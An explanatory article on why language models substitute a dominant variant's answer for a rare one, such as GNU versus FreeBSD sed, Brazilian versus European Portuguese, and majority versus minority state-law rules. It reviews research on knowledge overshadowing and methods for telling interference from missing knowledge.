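# Why language models replace rare variants with common ones, and how to measure it

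## What does it mean for a rare variant to be pulled toward a common one?

A language model learns to predict text from a large body of existing writing, which covers some subjects much more than others. When the right answer depends on which of two similar variants a person is asking about, and one variant is much more common in that writing, models tend to give the answer for the common variant even to people who need the other one. A user of FreeBSD, an operating system descended from Unix, may get a command written for Linux. A reader who wants European Portuguese may get Brazilian Portuguese, and someone who asks about one American state's law may get the rule that most other states apply.

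### One edit, two commands

The difference between two such systems can be very small. `sed` is a text-editing program that people run from the command line, and Unix-like systems have included it since the 1970s. Normally it prints the edited text on the screen. The option `-i` makes it change the file itself, which programmers call editing in place. To replace the first *a* on each line of a file with *b*, a user of GNU/Linux (Linux with the GNU project's standard tools) types:

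    sed -i 's/a/b/' file

On FreeBSD and macOS the same edit needs an extra pair of quotation marks:

    sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file

The quotation marks are an empty backup suffix. In every version, `sed` saves a copy of the original file if `-i` is given a suffix such as `.bak`. The *Command-Line Options* chapter of the GNU manual lists the suffix as optional; without one, `sed` overwrites the file and keeps no copy. FreeBSD's *SED(1)* requires a suffix, so a user who wants no backup has to supply an empty one, as the manual's example does with `''`. The macOS 15.2 edition has the same requirement and example.

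If someone runs the Linux form on FreeBSD, `sed` takes the next word, `s/a/b/`, as the suffix the option requires, and the word after that, `file`, as the editing command. Every `sed` command starts with a one-character code, and the table of codes in FreeBSD's source file *compile.c* contains no `f`. The program therefore stops with the message `invalid command code f` and leaves the file unchanged. Needham (2011), in *Sed*, described the same failure after moving a command from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, to a Mac. His file was called Rakefile, so the code in his message was `R`.

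Other file names produce more confusing messages. In *sed usage* on the FreeBSD Forums, a user who tried to edit `list.txt` got an error about extra characters after the `l` command, because `l` is a real `sed` command. Another participant blamed the file's line endings, but `sed` had not opened the file.

The FreeBSD form fails on Linux too. GNU `sed` accepts a suffix only when it is joined directly to `-i`, so it treats the separate `''` as an empty editing command and looks for a file named `s/a/b/`. Joining the suffix to the option, as in `sed -i.bak 's/a/b/' file`, works on both systems, as Maste (2021) noted in *Rationalizing sed -i/-I (in-place editing) argument handling*. No common standard specifies how `-i` should work. Wheeler (2011), in *Support in-place editing in sed (-iEXTENSION)*, asked the committee behind POSIX, the shared specification for Unix-like systems, to adopt the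 option, but it declined, partly because existing versions of `sed` handled `-i` differently.

### Variants, cues and diverging items

*Variants* are similar systems for which the same question has different answers, such as GNU `sed` and FreeBSD `sed`, two dialects, or two states' laws. In a pair of variants, the *dominant variant* appears far more often in a model's training data, and the *rare variant* is the other. Rarity is relative to the other member of the pair, so European Portuguese and British English are rare variants even though millions of people write them every day.

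A *cue* is the part of a prompt that identifies the intended variant, such as "on FreeBSD". It has to be exact enough to distinguish that variant from the others. "On BSD" is too vague for `sed`, because FreeBSD's close relatives NetBSD and OpenBSD accept the GNU form. Kortkamp (2021) pointed this out in *sed*, a bug report asking the FreeBSD project to do the same as everyone else.

A *diverging item* is a test question whose correct answer differs between the two variants. For GNU and FreeBSD `sed`, "How do you edit a file in place without a backup?" is a diverging item. Asking how to do it with a `.bak` backup is not, because `sed -i.bak` works in both, so a model that knew nothing about FreeBSD could still answer correctly. Only diverging items can reveal a *pull*, which is a model's tendency to give the dominant variant's answer when the question calls for the rare variant's.

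### How a model arrives at an answer

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The model learns these probabilities in stages. During *pretraining*, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in web pages, books and program code. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) say this stage includes instruction tuning on sample requests and answers, chat demonstrations, human feedback and safety training.

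*Training frequency* is how often a form occurs in all this material. Nayeem and Rafiei measured it for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms by dividing the American form's count by the pair's total count. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. When developers don't publish their training data, outside researchers can't count forms directly and have to estimate training frequency from public text.

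The output also depends on how the software picks each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a question names no operating system, and the model gives the GNU command a probability of 0.7 and the FreeBSD command 0.3. Sampling produces the FreeBSD command about three times in ten. Greedy decoding never produces it, because the two commands diverge at a single point, where the GNU continuation is always more probable. Greedy decoding thus turns a moderate preference into the same answer every time. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, so one answer is weak evidence of a tendency.

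Researchers can also skip the picking and read the probabilities directly. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products become extremely small, so it is usual to add logarithms instead. For a passage *s* made of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ:

log P(*s*) = log p(*x*₁) + log p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

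This *log-probability* is never above zero, and the nearer it lies to zero, the more the model expects the passage.

A model can give a sentence a low log-probability and still prefer it to the alternative. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) covers 67 kinds of contrast between an acceptable English sentence and an unacceptable one, with 1,000 pairs of each kind at each of three levels of word frequency. From the most common words to the rarest, the log-probability per word of the acceptable sentences fell by 2.58 on average, but the share of pairs in which a model rated the acceptable sentence higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

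The most informative measurement for variants is likewise a comparison between two candidate answers after the same prompt. But White and Arase put words of similar rarity into both sentences of a pair, so word frequency favored neither sentence. When the correct answer is a FreeBSD command and the alternative is a Linux one, the wrong answer has the advantage of being more common.

### Default, override, drift and blend

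Models show the influence of a dominant variant in four ways, which call for different tests and different remedies.

A *default* is the variant a model uses when the prompt contains no cue about which one to use. A model that answers "How do I replace a with b in a file?" with `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` has defaulted to GNU/Linux. To observe defaults, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, wrote 74 Portuguese dialogues that name neither Portugal nor Brazil. In one, the user's car is at the garage and the user asks what transport to take instead. The answer is likely to mention a bus, which is *autocarro* in Portugal and *ônibus* in Brazil. Most of the models tested leaned towards Brazilian Portuguese across the dialogues.

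An *override* is an answer that follows the dominant variant even though the prompt names the rare one. For example, a user writes "on FreeBSD" and still gets the GNU command. A contributor to FreeBSD Forums' *Improve Your ChatGPT FreeBSD Queries* complained that answers lean towards "Linuxisms" and that naming FreeBSD in the question helps only somewhat. That is one person's impression, but there is similar evidence from tests on languages. Ferreira and colleagues found that some models stayed closer to Brazilian Portuguese after an explicit request for European Portuguese, and Nayeem and Rafiei found that asking for British English weakened the American default without always removing it.

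Models don't always override the rare variant. In an example that vermaden (2025) posted to a FreeBSD mailing list, in *Re*, a user asked ChatGPT how to set a network address on FreeBSD with `ip`, a Linux command. ChatGPT replied that FreeBSD has no such command and recommended `ifconfig`, the correct tool. The prompt also told ChatGPT to rely on FreeBSD's handbook and manual pages, so we can't tell whether naming FreeBSD alone would have been enough.

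*Drift* is a gradual return to the dominant variant over a long answer or conversation. A model might write `sed -i ''` correctly in its first reply to a FreeBSD user and drop the quotation marks by the fourth. In *A Developer's Guide to Generative AI in FreeBSD*, Li warns programmers that models can lose track of earlier instructions in long sessions. Ferreira and colleagues looked for drift by asking for European Portuguese in the first turn only and scoring the first three replies. Most models whose first answers were strongly European kept writing that way, though Llama did not. Models whose first answers were only weakly European shifted towards Brazilian. Replies stayed steady when the prompt asked for Brazilian or didn't specify a variety. The drift therefore seems to favour the dominant variety, since a general increase in randomness should have changed the Brazilian answers too.

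A *blend* combines features of both variants in one answer. "Estou esperando o autocarro" ("I am waiting for the bus") joins the European noun to a verb form typical of Brazil. Ferreira and colleagues' language experts met such hybrids among the weaker models, which mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. In Portuguese a blend sounds odd but remains intelligible. In computing it can be worse than an answer wholly in the wrong variant, because it may work nowhere:

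    ip address show
    sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file

The first line fails on FreeBSD and the second fails on Linux.

Drift and blend can give the same feature counts over a whole answer, since both mix forms from the two variants. The order of the features distinguishes them. In drift, the rare variant's forms come early and the dominant variant's come late, whereas in a blend both appear together from the start.

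### When the common answer is a reasonable guess

Defaulting to the common variant can be good policy. If 95 of every 100 people who ask about `sed` use the GNU version, a model that always gives the GNU command serves 95 of them, and no other single answer does better. But this depends on who is asking, and training frequency is only a rough guide to that. In a school in Portugal, nearly every user wants European Portuguese, whatever the proportions on the web. Instead of guessing, a model can also give both commands or ask which system the user has.

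Once the prompt contains a cue, the argument from frequency collapses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

odds of the rare variant after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if the rare variant is wanted ÷ probability of the cue if the dominant one is wanted)

Suppose that one `sed` question in 100 concerns FreeBSD, so the initial odds are 1 to 99, and that people who want a FreeBSD command are 10,000 times more likely to write "on FreeBSD" than people who want a Linux one. The cue raises the odds to 10,000 to 99, or about 101 to 1 in favour of FreeBSD. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would also favour FreeBSD. An override is an error because the prompt has already supplied the information that the model would otherwise have to guess.

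Some prompts fall between these cases because they only hint at the rare variant. A user who writes *autocarro* in a question hasn't asked for European Portuguese, but has given good evidence of wanting it. Answering in Brazilian Portuguese is then harder to defend than a pure default, but less clearly wrong than an override. A prompt can also name a rare variant without suggesting that the user wants it. For example, someone who writes "I have moved from FreeBSD to Ubuntu" wants the Linux command.

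### Why similarity matters

Unequal frequency alone does not produce these errors. Most training data contains far more English than Portuguese, yet models rarely answer a Portuguese question in English, because every word of the question indicates the language. A question about FreeBSD contains fewer clues. In "How do I replace a with b in a file, in place, with sed on FreeBSD?", only the last of the 16 words distinguishes the question from one about Linux.

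The answers overlap just as much. Both commands begin with `sed -i '`, and the FreeBSD form only adds two quotation marks and a space to the Linux (GNU) form. In the training data, the GNU continuation has usually followed both the parts of the prompt other than the cue and the part of the command that the two forms share. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang and colleagues use the term *overshadowing* for a related effect, in which a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

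General knowledge of a variant may not supply the missing detail either. In White and Arase's tests, rare words did the most harm when the right choice depended on a fact about one particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object, and little when a visible grammatical ending gave the answer. Many differences between variants also depend on particular facts. For example, someone can know that FreeBSD uses `ifconfig` without knowing what must follow `-i` in its version of `sed`.

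Similar variants also diverge repeatedly, with identical text in between. After the extra quotation marks, the FreeBSD command continues exactly like the Linux one, and the next line of a script may differ again. If a model chose correctly at 98 per cent of these points, independently each time, an answer with 20 of them would be entirely correct only about two times in three. Real choices are not independent, because a model predicts later words partly from its own earlier ones. A correct FreeBSD command near the top can make later FreeBSD commands more likely, while a Linux command there can work against the cue in the prompt.

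## How can the pull be told apart from simply not knowing?

When a model gives a FreeBSD user the GNU form of `sed -i`, it may never have learned that FreeBSD requires a backup suffix, or it may have learned this and produced the GNU command anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases. Training on more text about FreeBSD would help a model that lacks the fact, but might do little for one that has the fact and fails to use it.

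*Sparse knowledge* means that the training data contained too little about the rare variant for the model to learn the answer. *Interference* means that the model learned something about the rare variant, but a competing response, learned from similar text about the dominant variant, weakens it. Both can affect the same answer.

Sparse knowledge and interference predict different errors. A model that knows little about FreeBSD should make scattered mistakes. It might invent an option, recommend the wrong program or misplace the quotation marks. These mistakes should become rarer as the model sees more text about FreeBSD, however much it has seen about Linux. Interference predicts *directed errors*, which are wrong answers that would have been right for the other variant. These should become more common as the model sees more text about Linux, because a response competes more strongly the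 more often the model has met it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, for instance, the error rate rose with the popularity of the common fact relative to the rare one.

Errors that favor the common variant can also come from not knowing the rare one. A model that has learned nothing about FreeBSD's `sed` may still have learned that FreeBSD resembles Linux, which makes the Linux command a sensible guess. To rule out such guesses, researchers can check separately that the model has stored the rule for the rare variant, or state the rule in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recall it.

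### How much rarity explains by itself

Early evidence of sparse knowledge came from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

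Rare questions might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on a second set of questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the necessary background text in front of them, so this shows that the rare questions were easy to answer from a text, but not whether the answers were easy to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence in a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained the model again on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those that had few. Exposure to a fact therefore helps cause correct answers, and the correlation isn't just due to some questions being harder.

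More recent models show the same dependence. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases, and each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance combined. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed this curve:

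quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Extra exposure therefore helps most when a model is close to recalling a topic reliably. According to the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches a score of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, and a model with 405 billion reaches it on topics with about 800.

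Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60%. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appeared in that data. Even so, 37 of the 38 models did better on topics with more published work.

However, the mistakes were less scattered than sparse knowledge would suggest. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. When these models had no answer, they fell back on common material. A common answer is therefore weak evidence of interference unless it is also the answer that the other variant would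 require, and even then it could be a guess.

Smith and colleagues also use the word "interference", but for a different effect. In their account, a model has to store more facts than it has room to keep separate, so each fact overlaps slightly with many others. The overlaps add up to background noise, and a rarely repeated fact is too weak to stand out from it. A larger model has less noise. This noise comes from many facts at once, whereas the pull comes from one particular variant.

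### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce

A model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors made without knowing the answer from errors made despite knowing it, and finds that the second kind is common across models and datasets.

In the leading models of early 2026, missing facts had become the smaller problem, at least for material on Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the fact and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They also asked four questions about the fact without the article, two direct and two reverse. For the fact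 that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, the model must name the club when given the band in a direct question, and the band when given the club in a reverse question.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without *thinking* (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two tests with the article, but as known only if it passed all four questions without it. Popular and obscure facts were scored the same way, though, and their storage rates differed by only a few percentage points, while their recall rates often differed by more than 25. So rarity seems to affect recall in these models much more than storage. With thinking, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall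 directly.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need as many as a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively, assuming that low accuracy meant the models hadn't learned the facts. Given the newer results, much of the shortfall may have been failed recall. But developers are likely to favor Wikipedia in training, and models could still lack a detail found only in a manual page or in one state's court decisions.

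Recall can fail without interference, because a memory can be hard to reach even when no other memory competes with it. The method would still transfer well to variants. A researcher could give a model FreeBSD's manual page up to the description of `-i`, let it continue, and then ask an ordinary question about editing a file on FreeBSD. A model that completes the manual correctly but answers the question with the GNU command has the knowledge and isn't using it.

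### Rare words without a competing variant

Rarity might also lower accuracy by making a prompt unfamiliar, even when the answer requires no rare fact. *FreqBLiMP*, the test of English grammar with common and rare words, indicates how large this effect is. In BLiMP, the older test it builds on, 9.3% of closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large collection of American English. In the version with the rarest words, 86.3% never occurred. Yet White and Arase report that average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%, so models can apply a familiar pattern to very unfamiliar material with little loss of accuracy.

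Facts about single words were the exception. A model can reliably prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced" only if it has learned that people can readjust things but can't flounce them. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on two sets of passive sentences like these was about 15 and 14 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common.

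About a third of the decline came from the sentences themselves rather than from a weakness in the models. Three native speakers judged a sample, and they also did worse on the contrasts where the models had declined. Among the pairs they could decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, and the share they couldn't decide roughly doubled. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

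A few contrasts became easier with rare words. Accuracy rose by 5 points on one that requires the verb to agree with its subject when another noun stands between them. White and Arase suggest that common words bring misleading associations that rare words lack. If so, a model can do better with something it has hardly seen than with something familiar that misleads it.

### Majority, minority and invented rules of law

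American state law allows a more direct test, because states can answer the same legal question differently. Lawyers call the rule that most states follow the *majority rule* and a rule that only a few follow a *minority rule*. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (Doyle and Tucker, ICML 2026) added a third kind, a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The study used the number of states that follow a rule as a stand-in for how often the rule appears in training data.

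The study covered damages (the money a court awards for a loss), hearsay (statements made outside court that someone offers as evidence) and noncompete agreements (which restrict an employee's freedom to work for a competitor). Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 short case descriptions for each area. Every prompt began with the same instruction to answer as a legal expert taking an exam, followed by one of the three rules and then the facts. The facts were simple enough that each rule gave a definite result, and the choice of rule changed the outcome.

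In a simplified example of such a comparison, an employee has signed a one-year noncompete agreement without a witness. The majority rule enforces agreements of reasonable length, the minority rule enforces none, and an invented rule enforces only those signed before a witness. The agreement is valid under the majority rule and invalid under the other two. A model might answer correctly under the invented rule but incorrectly under the minority rule, even though the facts and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

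Models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with invented rules in between, Doyle and Tucker found.

Sparse knowledge doesn't easily explain why the models did worse with minority rules, which they had probably seen in training, than with invented rules, which they couldn't have seen. Every prompt contained the rule, so the models didn't have to recall it. Practice could still matter, since a model has probably seen many courts apply the majority rule, fewer apply the minority rule and none apply the invented one. But in that case the models should have done worst with the invented rules. A little exposure to a rule could leave a model worse off than no exposure only if something harmful came with it.

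Interference can explain why models did worse on both of the less common kinds. Each contradicts the majority rule, so the model has to follow the prompt instead of an answer it has learned well. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often reverted to stored knowledge when the prompt asked them to assume something that contradicted it.

The majority rule competes with both real minority rules and invented ones, so it is less obvious why the real ones should suffer more. They may be more closely tied to the majority rule. Textbooks and judges often discuss the two together, so the wording of a minority rule may also lead the model to the majority rule's results. An invented rule has no such history, and its strangeness may even make the model attend to the text of the prompt. This explanation fits the similarity argument for `sed` commands,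 but the three-way comparison doesn't test it. Doyle and Tucker conclude only that uncommon rules "may experience interference" from the more common rules they contradict.

### Could something else explain the legal results?

The minority rules may have been harder to apply. A real rule often has exceptions or requires a court to weigh several factors, while researchers who invent a rule can keep it simple. The straightforward facts reduce this problem but don't remove it. Replacing the legal terms in all three rules with made-up words, while leaving the logic unchanged, would be a good check. If the minority rules still came last, their logic would be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the models' associations with the real rules would be the better explanation.

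Wording is a similar problem. Courts wrote the real rules over many years, and their phrasing can be dense, whereas a rule written for a test may be clearer. Testing several paraphrases of each rule, all of the same length and style, would show how much wording matters.

The set of questions was also small. Three areas with 8 to 12 fact patterns each make 24 to 36 cases for each kind of rule. If a model answers 80% of 36 cases correctly, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance moves such a figure) is nearly 7 percentage points, and for a single area with 12 cases it is nearly 12. The comparison between rules is more precise than this, because all three rules are tested on the same facts and an unusually hard case affects each of them. But there are still only three legal areas, so one awkward minority rule could pull down the whole average, and running more models on the same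 rules wouldn't correct for it.

Models may also differ from one another. Doyle and Tucker's abstract gives the overall order but no accuracies for individual models, which can hide a model that handles all three kinds equally well. Agreement between models would be only limited reassurance, because they learn from much of the same text and could all have difficulty with the same rule.

These objections don't show that sparse knowledge is the full explanation, because each adds another cause to account for the order. They do leave open how much of the gap between minority and invented rules comes from interference, and sorting the wrong answers would help answer that. If models applying a minority rule usually err by giving the majority rule's result, that suggests the majority rule is interfering, whereas confusion over a difficult rule should produce other kinds of mistakes too. This test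 requires questions with more than two possible answers, because with only two, every mistake under the minority rule matches the majority rule's answer.

### A similar test with chess

A larger set of cases with the same basic design comes from atomic chess, where a capture also removes pieces on neighboring squares. The board and notation are the same as in ordinary chess, but a move that is good in ordinary chess can be disastrous. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti collected 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones, in which the best ordinary move is a serious blunder under atomic rules. They gave each position to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under both sets of rules and measured how much each chosen move reduced the player's chance of winning.

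The models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones, in identical positions. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When Co and Konuganti removed the atomic rules from the prompt, performance collapsed, so the models had been making some use of them. The gap didn't show in a comparison that wasn't limited to positions where the two games call for different moves, which are the chess equivalent of diverging items.

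Atomic chess may be harder than ordinary chess, and selecting positions with a hidden trap adds to the difficulty. Without an invented variant for comparison, the size of the gap can't separate interference from difficulty as well as the legal study can. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, because Co and Konuganti repeatedly saw a model work out correctly that a move would fail under atomic rules and then play it.

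## Why does unequal training data produce the pull?

A cue as exact as "on FreeBSD" should easily outweigh the majority, but a weaker cue may not. Suppose a prompt doesn't name an operating system but mentions a file in `/usr/local/etc`, where FreeBSD keeps settings for third-party programs. If questions with otherwise similar wording are about Linux 100 times as often as FreeBSD, and FreeBSD users are 20 times as likely as Linux users to mention that folder, the mention lowers the odds for Linux from 100:1 to 5:1, which is still a probability of 83%.

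The hint shifts the odds considerably, but Linux is still more likely, so with greedy decoding a FreeBSD user who gives this hint gets the wrong command every time. To change the greedy answer, a hint has to shift the odds by a larger factor than the original ratio. If that ratio were 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the same hint would make FreeBSD more likely by 2 to 1.

This arithmetic is an idealization. It divides a known ratio by the known strength of a cue, but a language model has to learn from examples how much a cue matters, and a rare variant provides few of them. The arithmetic also explains defaults and missed hints better than overrides. The words "on FreeBSD" should have a weight in the thousands, so a model that still answers for Linux when the prompt includes them must be giving them much less.

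### Overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* divides a prompt into shared tokens, which appear with both the common fact and the rare one, and distinguishing tokens, which appear with only one of them. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day", so "Happy" is shared, and "New" and "Groundhog" are distinguishing. In this account, overshadowing occurs when a model responds as if the distinguishing tokens weren't there, so it gives the common answer, which most often follows the shared tokens.

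The paper measures this with a relative hallucination rate, *R*. If A is the dominant answer, *a* the distinguishing tokens of the dominant fact and *b* those of the rare fact, then:

R = p(A | shared tokens + *b*) ÷ p(A | shared tokens + *a*)

*R* is how often the model gives the dominant answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong, divided by how often it gives that answer to the dominant prompt, where it is right. The division adjusts for models that haven't learned the dominant answer well. A model that gives the Linux command for 60% of FreeBSD questions and 80% of Linux questions has an *R* of 75%. At 100%, the Linux command appears equally often whether the prompt says "Linux" or "FreeBSD".

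*R* counts only directed errors, so a model that answers every FreeBSD question with nonsense scores zero. *R* also doesn't measure whether the model had stored the rare answer.

Three quantities are supposed to determine *R*. The popularity ratio *P* is the number of training examples of the dominant fact divided by the number of the rare one. The relative length *L* is the number of shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. In a 16-word question about `sed` where only the word "FreeBSD" distinguishes, *L* is 16 if we count words instead of tokens. The third quantity, *S*, is the number of parameters in the model. When one quantity varies and the other two stay fixed, the paper's *log-linear law* gives:

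R = α log(P ÷ P₀)  or  R = β log(L ÷ L₀)  or  R = γ log(S ÷ S₀)

The Greek letters set how steeply *R* rises, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the values at which *R* would be zero. A logarithm grows by the same amount whenever its input doubles, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 should add as much to *R* as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

### The evidence for a log-linear law

No one can count every way a web-sized collection expresses a fact, so the researchers made their own training data from random tokens. For a ratio of 100:1, they combined the same shared tokens with 100 different distinguishing tokens to make 100 prompts with the same answer, then added one prompt with another distinguishing token and a different answer. They made 100 such groups for each ratio, using ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, and varied the relative length from 1:1 to 100:1. The models ranged from Pythia with 160 million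 parameters to a version of Llama with 13 billion. *R* rose roughly linearly with the logarithms of the ratio, the relative length and the model size.

The number of rare examples in a group stayed fixed while the number of dominant ones grew, so the rise in *R* with popularity points to interference. But a model that had not stored the rare answer might also produce the common one more often after seeing it 100 times instead of twice. The paper's decoding method, CoDA, recovered some suppressed answers without further training, so the models had stored at least those answers.

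The researchers then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on invented facts written in ordinary English. The tasks included dates, places, gender, negation, logic and simple arithmetic. In one group of questions about where events took place, the answer was Dubai for five events and Istanbul for a sixth. Curves fitted to the random-token results predicted *R* on these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

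Models trained on real text show signs of the same effect. The researchers asked OLMo, a model with public training data, to list outstanding male nurses. That data mentions female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones, and the model's list included a woman and a soccer player. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be better known than the correct ones, or to appear more often alongside the subject of the question. For example, a model asked who directed a film may name a more famous director. But a model that knew nothing about the film might also guess a famous name.

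Outside the controlled experiments, the evidence that relative length matters is only anecdotal. When the researchers told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that they had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% probability that the cat was alive. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the famous thought experiment, it gave 50%.

### How far the law can be trusted

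Random tokens make the counts exact and remove any help from earlier knowledge, but they also remove much of what distinguishes real variants. FreeBSD's name appears in manuals, forum posts and source code, alongside words that Linux pages rarely contain. A random token in a group of 101 prompts has no such distinctive context. So at the same ratio, the pull could be weaker in real text than in the experiment.

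The design does resemble real variants in another way, which is that many names lead to the same answer. When 100 distinguishing tokens lead to one answer, a model can ignore that position in the prompt and still be right 100 times out of 101. Similarly, Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora all lead to the GNU form of `sed`, and the names of many American states lead to the majority rule. Training therefore does little to make a model use the name until the data includes an exception.

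*R* can't keep rising in a straight line against a logarithm, because it can't exceed 100%. Much the same group had already reached that limit in earlier experiments, which trained models on random tokens (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*). *R* for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, was 74.3% at 10:1, 88.1% at 25:1, 99.8% at 50:1 and 100% at 100:1. Many real pairs of variants are more unequal than 100:1.

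The cue arithmetic suggests a curve that stays between 0 and 1. If a cue is always worth *K*, the probability of the dominant answer is *P* ÷ (*P* + *K*). Plotted against the logarithm of *P*, this is an S-shape, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. If we treat *R* as that probability, which is only approximately right, the results for Pythia 2.8B imply a *K* between about 4 and 8 at all four ratios. For Mistral, *K* is about 3.4 at 10:1 and 25:1 but only 0.1 at 50:1. The larger majority alone doesn't explain Mistral's result at 50:1, because the cue itself had lost almost all its weight.

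The 8% prediction error also needs careful interpretation because the slope seems to depend heavily on the task. In the 2024 experiments, Pythia 410M at a ratio of 100:1 had an *R* of 92.4% on random tokens, 60.0% on places and 26.3% on dates. Differences in relative length may account for some of this, but no curve based on popularity and size alone could fit all three. *R* also didn't always rise with popularity. On negation, the same model's *R* was 33.3% at 10:1, then 44.4%, 36.1% and 41.7% as popularity increased.

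### Do larger models overshadow more?

Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more. They suggest that a larger model generalizes better, so it extends the common pattern to prompts where the pattern doesn't apply. The 2024 results on random tokens are the most useful check, because they include five sizes from one family:

| Model | Parameters | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average of four ratios |
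|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
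| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |

The largest Pythia model is about 17 times the size of the smallest, but its average is only 4.8 points higher, and at 100:1 it does slightly better. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia, yet the two differ by 6.6 points. Most of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from comparing different families, which also differ in design and earlier training. The 2025 paper says its models were trained from scratch, which should remove the influence of earlier training, but its appendix describes the Llama-2 run on random tokens as fine-tuning.

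Results on ordinary facts suggest the opposite. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recalled rarely discussed topics better, although those topics had no particular common alternative that a model might substitute. A larger model might learn both a common pattern and its exceptions sooner. If so, the result would depend on when in training someone tests the model.

### When overshadowing appears during training

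Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed roughly this in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, using a method they call PhantomCircuit. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random-token data of the same design and measured *R* after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. *R* often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began overshadowing sooner and recovered sooner.

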